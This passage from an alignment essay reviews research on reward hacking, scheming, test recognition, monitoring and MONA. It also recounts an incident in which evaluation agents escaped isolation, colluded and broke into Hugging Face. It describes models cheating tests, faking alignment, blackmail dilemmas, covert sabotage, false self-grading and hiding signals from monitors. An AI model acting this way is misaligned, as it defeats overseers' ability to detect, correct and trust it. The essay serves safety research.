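The most important result for the dispute between the two planners comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in Anthropic production coding environments with loopholes the models could exploit. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on the programming tasks also began pretending to share their trainers' aims, reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging AI safety research.

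MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried inoculation prompting, in which the instructions described the cheating as acceptable. These models still cheated, but this did not lead to wider misbehaviour. Varied safety training and preventing the cheating also worked, but inoculation prompting was the most reliable.

Training rewarded the same kind of act with and without permission, but only the models without permission were repeatedly betraying trust in a small way. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whichever patterns of thought led to the rewarded behaviour. It also supports the indifference claim, since something other than the score determined what kind of model training produced.

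Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. In the permissive version, they also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They ran the training five times for each version.

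They then tested the models with automated audits and two staged dilemmas. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that could detect misaligned AI. In the other, a trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, and the scenario made clear that its employer would then expand the assistant's role. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures into one score, where higher meant worse behaviour. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than before training. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

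The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the misalignment, which rose as the models switched from honest attempts to cheating and then levelled off. Once every attempt at a problem passes, each one scores the average, so training no longer strengthens or weakens any of them.

As a control that bears directly on the selection claim, Jose and Stastny trained other copies in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. These copies showed no such rise in misalignment, so practice at programming tasks did not seem harmful in itself. But 24 steps of training is very little practice, and if the tests in that version were still wrong, the models would have had hardly any success to learn from.

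Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the permissive attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the scores in the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability of this would be 1 in 126.

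What a model says about an act is therefore a poor guide to how practising it will change the model. Jose and Stastny think that pre-training creates a strong association between cheating and bad character, and that their documents changed the model's opinions but left this association in place. They could create a new association more easily. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions.

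### Replications that disagree

Others have had less success reproducing Anthropic's result. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. The models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs, especially on the blackmail and framing dilemmas. The instruction that invited the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret.

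*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reward hacking did not lead to egregious misalignment in models trained only by reinforcement learning. It contrasts this method with Anthropic's, which also trained on synthetic documents. The documents can't fully explain the difference in results, because Jose and Stastny's first set of models became misaligned without them. The outcome may depend on how strongly a model already associates cheating with villainy, which nobody has measured across these models.

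Inoculation prompting also has a less encouraging interpretation. A model trained with permission in its instructions may learn to misbehave only when its instructions look like that, and most tests leave the permission out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only with certain cues in the context. If that happened here, the permission changed when the model misbehaves more than it changed the model's aims. The experiments show that framing changes what generalises, but they don't yet show how much it changes those aims.

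Cheating seems to come from a short-run aim or a habit, since it is rewarded as soon as the tests pass. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned in a small, openly available testbed carried over to kinds of tasks the models had not seen in training. Framing a colleague to gain influence is closer to what a harmful planner would do, but the scenario offers the model that influence directly and ends within one transcript. None of these studies tested whether a model would give up an immediate reward for influence much later.

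### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Some of these ideas got an unintended test outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet, and broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

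Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

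An early account in Fortune (2026) said the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents had already worked out what answer to submit, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have submitted the answer at once.

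The agents showed all of the payment agent's habits. They divided the work among themselves, treated restrictions as obstacles, collected access and information, saved copies of their notes and tried to predict what a reviewer would accept. They used these skills to pursue a project nobody had assigned, keep it going for several days and defeat the security of two companies. This is the best real-world evidence so far for the transfer claim, at least for harmful projects that involve computers and scoring systems. It doesn't establish that the agents learned those skills from short tasks, because OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model.

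The incident is little evidence that the agents had a long-run goal. An agent that wanted lasting power would have valued a foothold in another company's systems even if it didn't help with the test. One of the main coordinators on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. When agents wrote about falsifying their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI, in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw.

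The agents' concern was with passing this test, but it could extend to other agents' episodes as well as their own. Some ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own task because the results would help the others. Many of these agents believed that their own attempt was already spoiled, so they had little to lose, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. At least one agent abandoned such an experiment because the risk to its own task was too great.

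Wijk and colleagues say that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but that over 90 per cent of those active on the message board at its height joined in anyway. One agent refused because it considered another agent's actions malicious. Knowing that the attack was wrong restrained very few of them, which is a problem for Karnofsky's hope that a realistic amount of training would teach systems to avoid obviously unintended actions.

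One of the investigators published an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. If so, instrumental subgoals can cause serious harm within a few days, even when agents have no goal beyond a test. Christiano's example of an agent that alters logs to improve its hourly score is similar.

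The evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote, and a system with a hidden aim might not write it down. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

The investigation also did not establish how training had produced the behaviour, which is what the selection claim is about. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that did so earned more reward, training would have strengthened the practice, but no outsider has been able to check whether they did. METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent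 root cause investigations*. The action plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which suggests the company does not see the problem as purely one of security.

### Wrong aims with short horizons

In the experiments that produced clearly wrong behaviour, the training had either rewarded it (the programming tests that rewarded cheating), supplied examples of it (the examples with hidden flaws) or failed to distinguish it from the right behaviour (the coin that never moved). None of these studies shows that rewarding honest success at short tasks makes a model harmful. The two results that come closest to testing this, from the programming environment without loopholes and from the end of OLMo's training, both suggest that it doesn't, though neither is strong evidence. The evidence supports a narrower version of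 the selection claim, which is that training that rewards cheating makes cheating more common and, in some models, makes other misconduct more common too.

No study found a model that carried a goal from one episode into the distant future. This is only modestly reassuring, because the tests can detect only systems that misbehave during testing. Suppose a harmful planner would pass such tests 95 per cent of the time and an honest one always would. If the odds that a model was harmful were 1 to 99, a pass would lower them only to about 1 to 104. A failure would be much more informative, but the failures so far have come from systems that did little to hide their behaviour from people, whereas a successful harmful planner would have to hide its behaviour.

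The results on permission also suggest that a company should find out which of the rewarded repairs were really cheats, and whether the agent had reason to think anyone would mind, if it wants to know what its payment agent has learned.

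## Training signals and tests that might tell the two planners apart

The honest and harmful planners tie in training only if they behave identically on every training input and the training signal depends only on behaviour. Developers can try to break the first condition by changing what they reward or which situations the agent meets, so that the two planners have reason to act differently. They can try to break the second by also examining something other than behaviour, such as the network's activations or the agent's written reasoning.

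### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. If an episode has three steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, training adjusts the first step to raise r₁ + r₂ + r₃. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting the connection to later rewards. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, adjusts each step to raise only

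reward for this step + approval for this step

"Myopic" means short-sighted. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer must give it without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the payment agent has to write tests for its repair and then make the repair. The agent gets one score from a reviewer for the tests and a second score for the share of those tests that the repair passes.

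| Tests the agent writes | Score for tests | Score for repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is 0.3 higher. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8 when it adjusts the first step, so it favours the thorough tests, even if the reviewer has never thought of the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back. Both versions tried this strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

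In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model made almost perfect decisions and rarely triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model made the right decision about 70 per cent of the time, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

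The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, explains why they would accept cheating within a single step in exchange for preventing cheating across several. A single step is easier to judge, and developers can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. The method does not prevent cheating within a step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

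### What approval changes for the two planners

If the honest and harmful planners take the same steps, they get the same approval, so MONA leaves their odds unchanged. But it weakens some of the influences that could have favoured the wrong planner. In the earlier example of faulty tests, the honest planner lost 0.02 per task on average because it reported the fault instead of writing in the expected answer. A reviewer who approves of the report can remove that loss. Ordinary training might also reinforce keeping a bank password after the agent has finished with it, if the password turned out to be useful an hour later. With MONA, the agent gets credit for keeping it only if the reviewer thinks that's a good idea at the time.

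This protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. If approval depends entirely on real outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

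Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained network as the overseer. The task, taken from the original study, is to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. In the original data, the ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best of Heath's trained overseers, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath had trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that the trained overseer prevents it, because an agent that can barely do the task has had little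 chance to learn to cheat.

MONA also lowers performance, since it prevents an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

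In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that process-based supervision could limit an AI system so much that it achieves nothing important. He imagines a system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory treats steel. To reward this properly, an auditor would have to recognise that this proposal, out of perhaps a million similar ones, is the one that moves the project forward. That could require knowing the project as well as the system does. The auditor also can't tell whether the system really lacks the information it asks for, since it earns approval for any question that looks sensible.

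A commenter on the blog post raised a similar worry about agents that use computers, which might learn to take actions that look good and accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, who helped develop MONA, expected less trouble. He argued that an overseer who carelessly approved of opening a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table would see the mistake in the record and approve of going back. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. Shah's answer seems right for tasks that divide into familiar steps, such as a payment repair. Byrnes's objection is stronger for research, where the value of a step may be clear only to someone who has done the previous hundred steps.

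Byrnes agrees that judging proposed steps would solve one problem, in which an agent happens to gain a little power unnoticed, does better as a result, and grows bolder as training rewards it. But he doesn't think it would keep a system's goals short-term. To predict what an auditor will approve, the system has to form expectations about the future, because the auditor does too. A system with long-term goals would often propose steps that the auditor liked, so training could strengthen those goals even though it rewarded only the next step. The goals would conflict with approval only in an unusual situation, such as a real chance to escape, and by then it might be too late to correct them.

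Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its later selves to them, but they point out that training gives it no incentive to do so. MONA ensures that short-run training optimizes only over the short run, but it can't guarantee that the agent's aims are short-run too.

### Rules that hold only when somebody is watching

Byrnes has also argued that a much wider class of rewards would eventually lead to scheming. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what a system does and what happens in the world, not on what the system is thinking. Almost every reward used today is behaviourist. No overseer catches every violation, so such a reward always favours "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" but only sometimes favours "follow the rules".

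Suppose the payment agent has 100 chances to cut a corner. Each time it does so, it gains a point if the reviewers miss it and loses a point if they notice, and they would notice in 95 of the 100 cases. Never cutting a corner scores 0, and always cutting one scores 5 − 95 = −90. Cutting corners only in the five cases the reviewers would miss scores 5. If the reviewers improve and would notice 99, this last policy scores only 1, but that is still the highest of the three. Byrnes thinks the agent would come to like breaking rules undetected and would generalise from small cases to large ones. He thinks it would eventually be glad to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet, because an escaped copy with money and computers could help with almost any aim.

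Shah answered in the comments that overseers don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. In the same example, an agent that can't tell which corners are safe to cut gains nothing if overseers catch half of the ones it cuts. If the penalty is 19 points instead of 1, the agent comes out ahead only if more than 95 per cent go unnoticed.

Shah's main reply was that a reward depends on what the system did over some limited period, T, so training should teach a system to want secret power only if that power raises its reward within T. At present T is fairly short. Copying itself to the internet would do little to raise a system's score on a repair that ends within the hour. Shah agreed that systems might still acquire long-term desires by accident, which is partly why he wants to use MONA, but he thought this made scheming possible rather than inevitable.

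Byrnes replied that he had in mind future systems that learn much as a human brain does, with a model of the world and plans based on it. He argued that how far ahead such systems plan does not depend on the period over which they have received rewards. His example was his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Byrnes considers the argument weaker for present language models, which get most of their abilities from reading text. Another commenter expected T to grow to a year or even ten years, because much of the most valuable work depends on long memory and can't easily be broken into short pieces.

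The boy's plan is a good counterexample to the claim that short rewards guarantee short aims. It doesn't show that rewards for short tasks favour a harmful long-run aim, and the plan may come more from what he has heard about adult life than from his own rewards. Shah's argument gives a reason why hour-long tasks wouldn't produce a harmful planner, but it offers no way to remove one that arose for another reason, because a harmful planner willing to wait loses nothing by behaving well for an hour.

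### Putting choices about power into training

A direct way to make the planners act differently is to give them choices on which they disagree. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the idea with a network that learns to recognise forks. If its training pictures only show forks with three to five tines, it will probably do badly on forks with two or six. A system trained on conversations and small tasks would be much further from its training if it were left to decide how to run the world.

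The essay therefore proposes training on many generated scenarios about such decisions. In one, a user argues persuasively that the system should help copy its own weights out of the company's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the system realises that it could influence the people around it so that the world ran in ways almost everyone would prefer. Developers would vary the details and settings widely. The scenarios could be a small proportion of all training, which would keep the cost down. The CoinRun results suggest that a small proportion can be enough, since moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels made agents much more likely to seek it.

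Perhaps 2 per cent of the payment agent's repairs could be tests that include an apparent chance to take permanent control of the company's servers. Suppose a harmful planner tries to take control whenever it doesn't recognise the test, and loses a point each time it tries. If it recognises half of the tests, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 points per task. With the exponential weighting used earlier, 500 steps would turn even odds between the two planners into 1 to 148 against the harmful one. If it recognises 95 per cent of the tests, it loses only 0.001 points per task, and the odds become about 1 to 1.65. If it recognises them all, the odds don't change.

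The same training would favour the harmful planners that were best at recognising tests. Suppose half of them recognise every test and the rest recognise only one test in two. After 500 steps, training has removed almost all the weight on the second group and none from the first. The total weight on harmful planners has fallen by about half, but more than 99 per cent of what remains is on planners that the tests can't expose.

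Byrnes thinks developers should stage such temptations as a check, but he doubts that punishing a system for giving in to them would change its aims. If guards repeatedly catch a prisoner escaping and punish him, he learns more about what gets him caught, but he will still leave if a riot gives him an easy way out. The comparison is convincing for a system that already has the harmful aim. It is less convincing early in training, when the system's aims are still forming and may not yet include a harmful one.

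*Broadening the training set for alignment* raises another risk. Suppose developers train a system to reason well and seek power ruthlessly, then add a little training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A good enough reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The essay presents this as an extreme case that ordinary development could resemble, since companies also train systems to solve hard problems and keep users engaged. The effects of the added scenarios are more likely to last if the payment agent's other tasks reward the same restraint.

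### Systems that recognise a test

Researchers can partly measure how well real models recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study, conducted with OpenAI, of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The researchers gave the models written rules against secretly breaking instructions and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training, on behaviours such as sabotage, reward hacking and deliberately poor performance. They also counted how often the models wrote that they were being evaluated.

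| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of evaluation before | Mentions of evaluation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A model may take fewer covert actions because it has become more honest or because it has become better at spotting tests. The researchers altered o3's reasoning about being evaluated and found that such reasoning made it take fewer covert actions. But the increase in written mentions of being evaluated can't easily explain the whole fall. Even if every additional mention had prevented a covert action, that would account for only about 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate fell, and 4.6 of the 8.4 points for o4-mini. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, and these figures don't measure how often that happened.

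Recognition of tests also rose without training against scheming. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that OpenAI carried out only to improve the model's abilities. The early version mentioned being evaluated in 2.0 per cent of responses, and the late version in 20.6 per cent. The payment agent learns on its repairs to predict what a reviewer will accept, so training on short tasks may make it better at recognising tests, whichever aim it has.

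The models in the study were still unreliable at this. They often misjudged what an evaluation was for, and sometimes misbehaved even when they judged correctly. Apollo Research found no sign of a model actively pursuing a harmful goal over a longer period. Its more recent work gives some reason to expect the difficulty to grow. In July 2026 it reported that reinforcement learning as companies practise it increases reward-seeking, even as visible misbehaviour becomes rarer. It has also reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A harmful planner would need to do this, but a model trying to keep a good goal might too.

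The most useful remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The company could take real repairs from its records and change one fact in each, such as whether the agent still has access to the bank's server after the job. The honest planner gives up the access, so the harmful planner must either do the same and lose the opportunity or keep the access and risk exposure. A cautious harmful planner has to decline more real opportunities when more of them look like tests, which limits the damage it can do even if nobody identifies it.

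### Looking inside the network

An agent that behaves well whenever it might be in a test may still have different activations from an honest agent. Byrnes favours using such differences in the reward. He believes human social instincts work partly this way, because some of the brain's reward signals respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens. That would explain why someone can feel guilty about a theft nobody saw. A commenter objected that a system might learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere, so the exception "unless you can get away with it" would cover checks on its thoughts as well as its behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed, and he doesn't claim every reward based on thoughts would be safe.

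In the experiments described earlier, researchers could read a Sokoban player's plan from its activations, but probes of language models sometimes found information that the models didn't use. If a probe of the payment agent found the idea of taking over the servers, it might only have detected knowledge that this was possible, which an honest security engineer would also have.

Researchers need examples of both planners to build a detector, but nobody has a confirmed harmful one. They can instead plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether a method finds it. The study with OpenAI planted such an aim, but to test training rather than detectors. The researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor they called GPT-5, and the model became much more likely to act covertly in ways unrelated to that aim. Training against scheming largely suppressed the aim, but further probing still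 found cases where the model put it before the rules.

This result is encouraging for detection because a hidden aim is easier to notice when it affects unrelated behaviour. But it is an easy case, since the researchers did not try to make the model resist the later training. A harmful planner that understood its position would try to avoid giving itself away on other tasks. An aim that developers install over a short period may also leave clearer traces than one that formed gradually along with the agent's skills.

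Even an imperfect detector would be useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 trained agents are harmful planners, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 9 harmful agents and about 10 honest ones, so a flagged agent has nearly an even chance of being harmful. Only one of the 981 unflagged agents is harmful. Ordinary repair scores would have left each agent's chance of being harmful at 1 in 100, however many repairs the company checked. These rates are invented, and a company could measure the real ones only on agents with planted aims.

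### Reading what the agent writes

Reviewers can learn about an agent's internal reasoning more easily if it reasons in writing before it acts. Two payment agents might issue the same command to read the transaction records, while one writes that it needs them to find the double charges and the other writes that good scores will get it deployed. Both get the same reward for the repair, but anyone who reads their reasoning can immediately tell them apart.

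In one of the evaluations with OpenAI, researchers asked o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately performing poorly and told it that an honest grade would keep the model from being deployed. Sometimes it graded honestly only because it had correctly reasoned that it was being tested. In rare cases it believed a claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and it deliberately gave a false grade. Researchers who saw only the grades would have mistaken the first kind of response for simple honesty.

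Written reasoning is a good source of evidence as long as the agent needs it to plan. A harmful planner that wants to keep control of a company for years has a lot to work out, and the unwritten planning that researchers have found inside language models covers only short stretches. But a habit or a brief thought could be enough to get the planner through an hour-long repair task with its hidden aim unchanged. The reasoning can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research found models using words in unusual senses, and pages of reasoning that weighed many actions without reaching a clear conclusion. OpenAI says the study's results depend on being able to read and trust what the models write.

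The loan experiment shows how reviewers can test a written explanation without trusting it. The model's summaries never mentioned nationality, so the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality affected its decisions. The company could give its agent the same repair twice, once with a note that a good result will lead to wider deployment. If the agent worked differently with the note, its stated reasons would be incomplete. A harmful planner that always did its best work would pass this check, so reviewers would also need to vary other facts that matter only to a planner with a longer-term goal.

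Developers could also reward clear reasoning. One commenter on MONA suggested showing a human two possible next steps in a model's reasoning and asking which is better. The human would mark down any leap that was hard to follow, even a correct one, and prefer several clear steps to the same conclusion. For very long reasoning, AI debaters would point out problems, such as a step that only restates an earlier one. This might keep the reasoning readable, but it also trains the agent to write reasoning that wins approval, which can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the agent is doing.

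### Keeping some signals out of training

A detector measures only a sign of a bad aim. If developers penalise an agent whenever the detector goes off, the agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the aim or by hiding the sign, and training reinforces either change. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money and discovers that it can do so with malicious software, which a scanner catches. If developers then penalise the agent for setting off the scanner, ordinary training may teach it to disguise the software instead of giving up the scheme. The scheme would then be harder to notice than if they had never trained on the alarms.

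Their loan experiment supports part of this argument. It shows that a model can earn high reward by using forbidden information while a monitor reports almost nothing. It doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model would have earned more by mentioning nationality openly, but it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began. The reward for good decisions pushed the model to use the information, and this existing reluctance would explain why it did so through tone.

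Suppose the company with 1,000 agents trains against its detector until no agent sets it off. Of the 9 harmful planners that the detector had flagged, training might make 6 honest and teach 3 to avoid detection. With the one that the detector had always missed, 4 harmful planners would remain, down from 10, and the detector would flag none of them. If the company had discarded the flagged agents instead, only one harmful planner would have remained among 981 agents, and the detector would still have worked on the next batch.

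A detector can remain reliable when developers discard each agent it flags and train a new one from scratch. If the attempts are independent and the starting odds are as assumed, an agent that passes on the fifth attempt is no more likely to be harmful than one that passes on the first, although four alarms in a row would suggest that the starting odds were worse than the company thought. The detector loses its value when developers keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, because they are selecting for whatever it misses, just as late correction selects for tampering.

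This is a reason to use some signals for training and keep others for testing. The company can train on reviewers' approval of individual steps and on staged choices about power, since both reward behaviour it wants in any case. Probes of the network and readers of the agent's private reasoning are more valuable as tests, provided that few training decisions depend on their results. Under this policy, the company gives up a possible improvement in the agent's aims each time a test raises an alarm, but it can still find out whether anything else it tried has worked.
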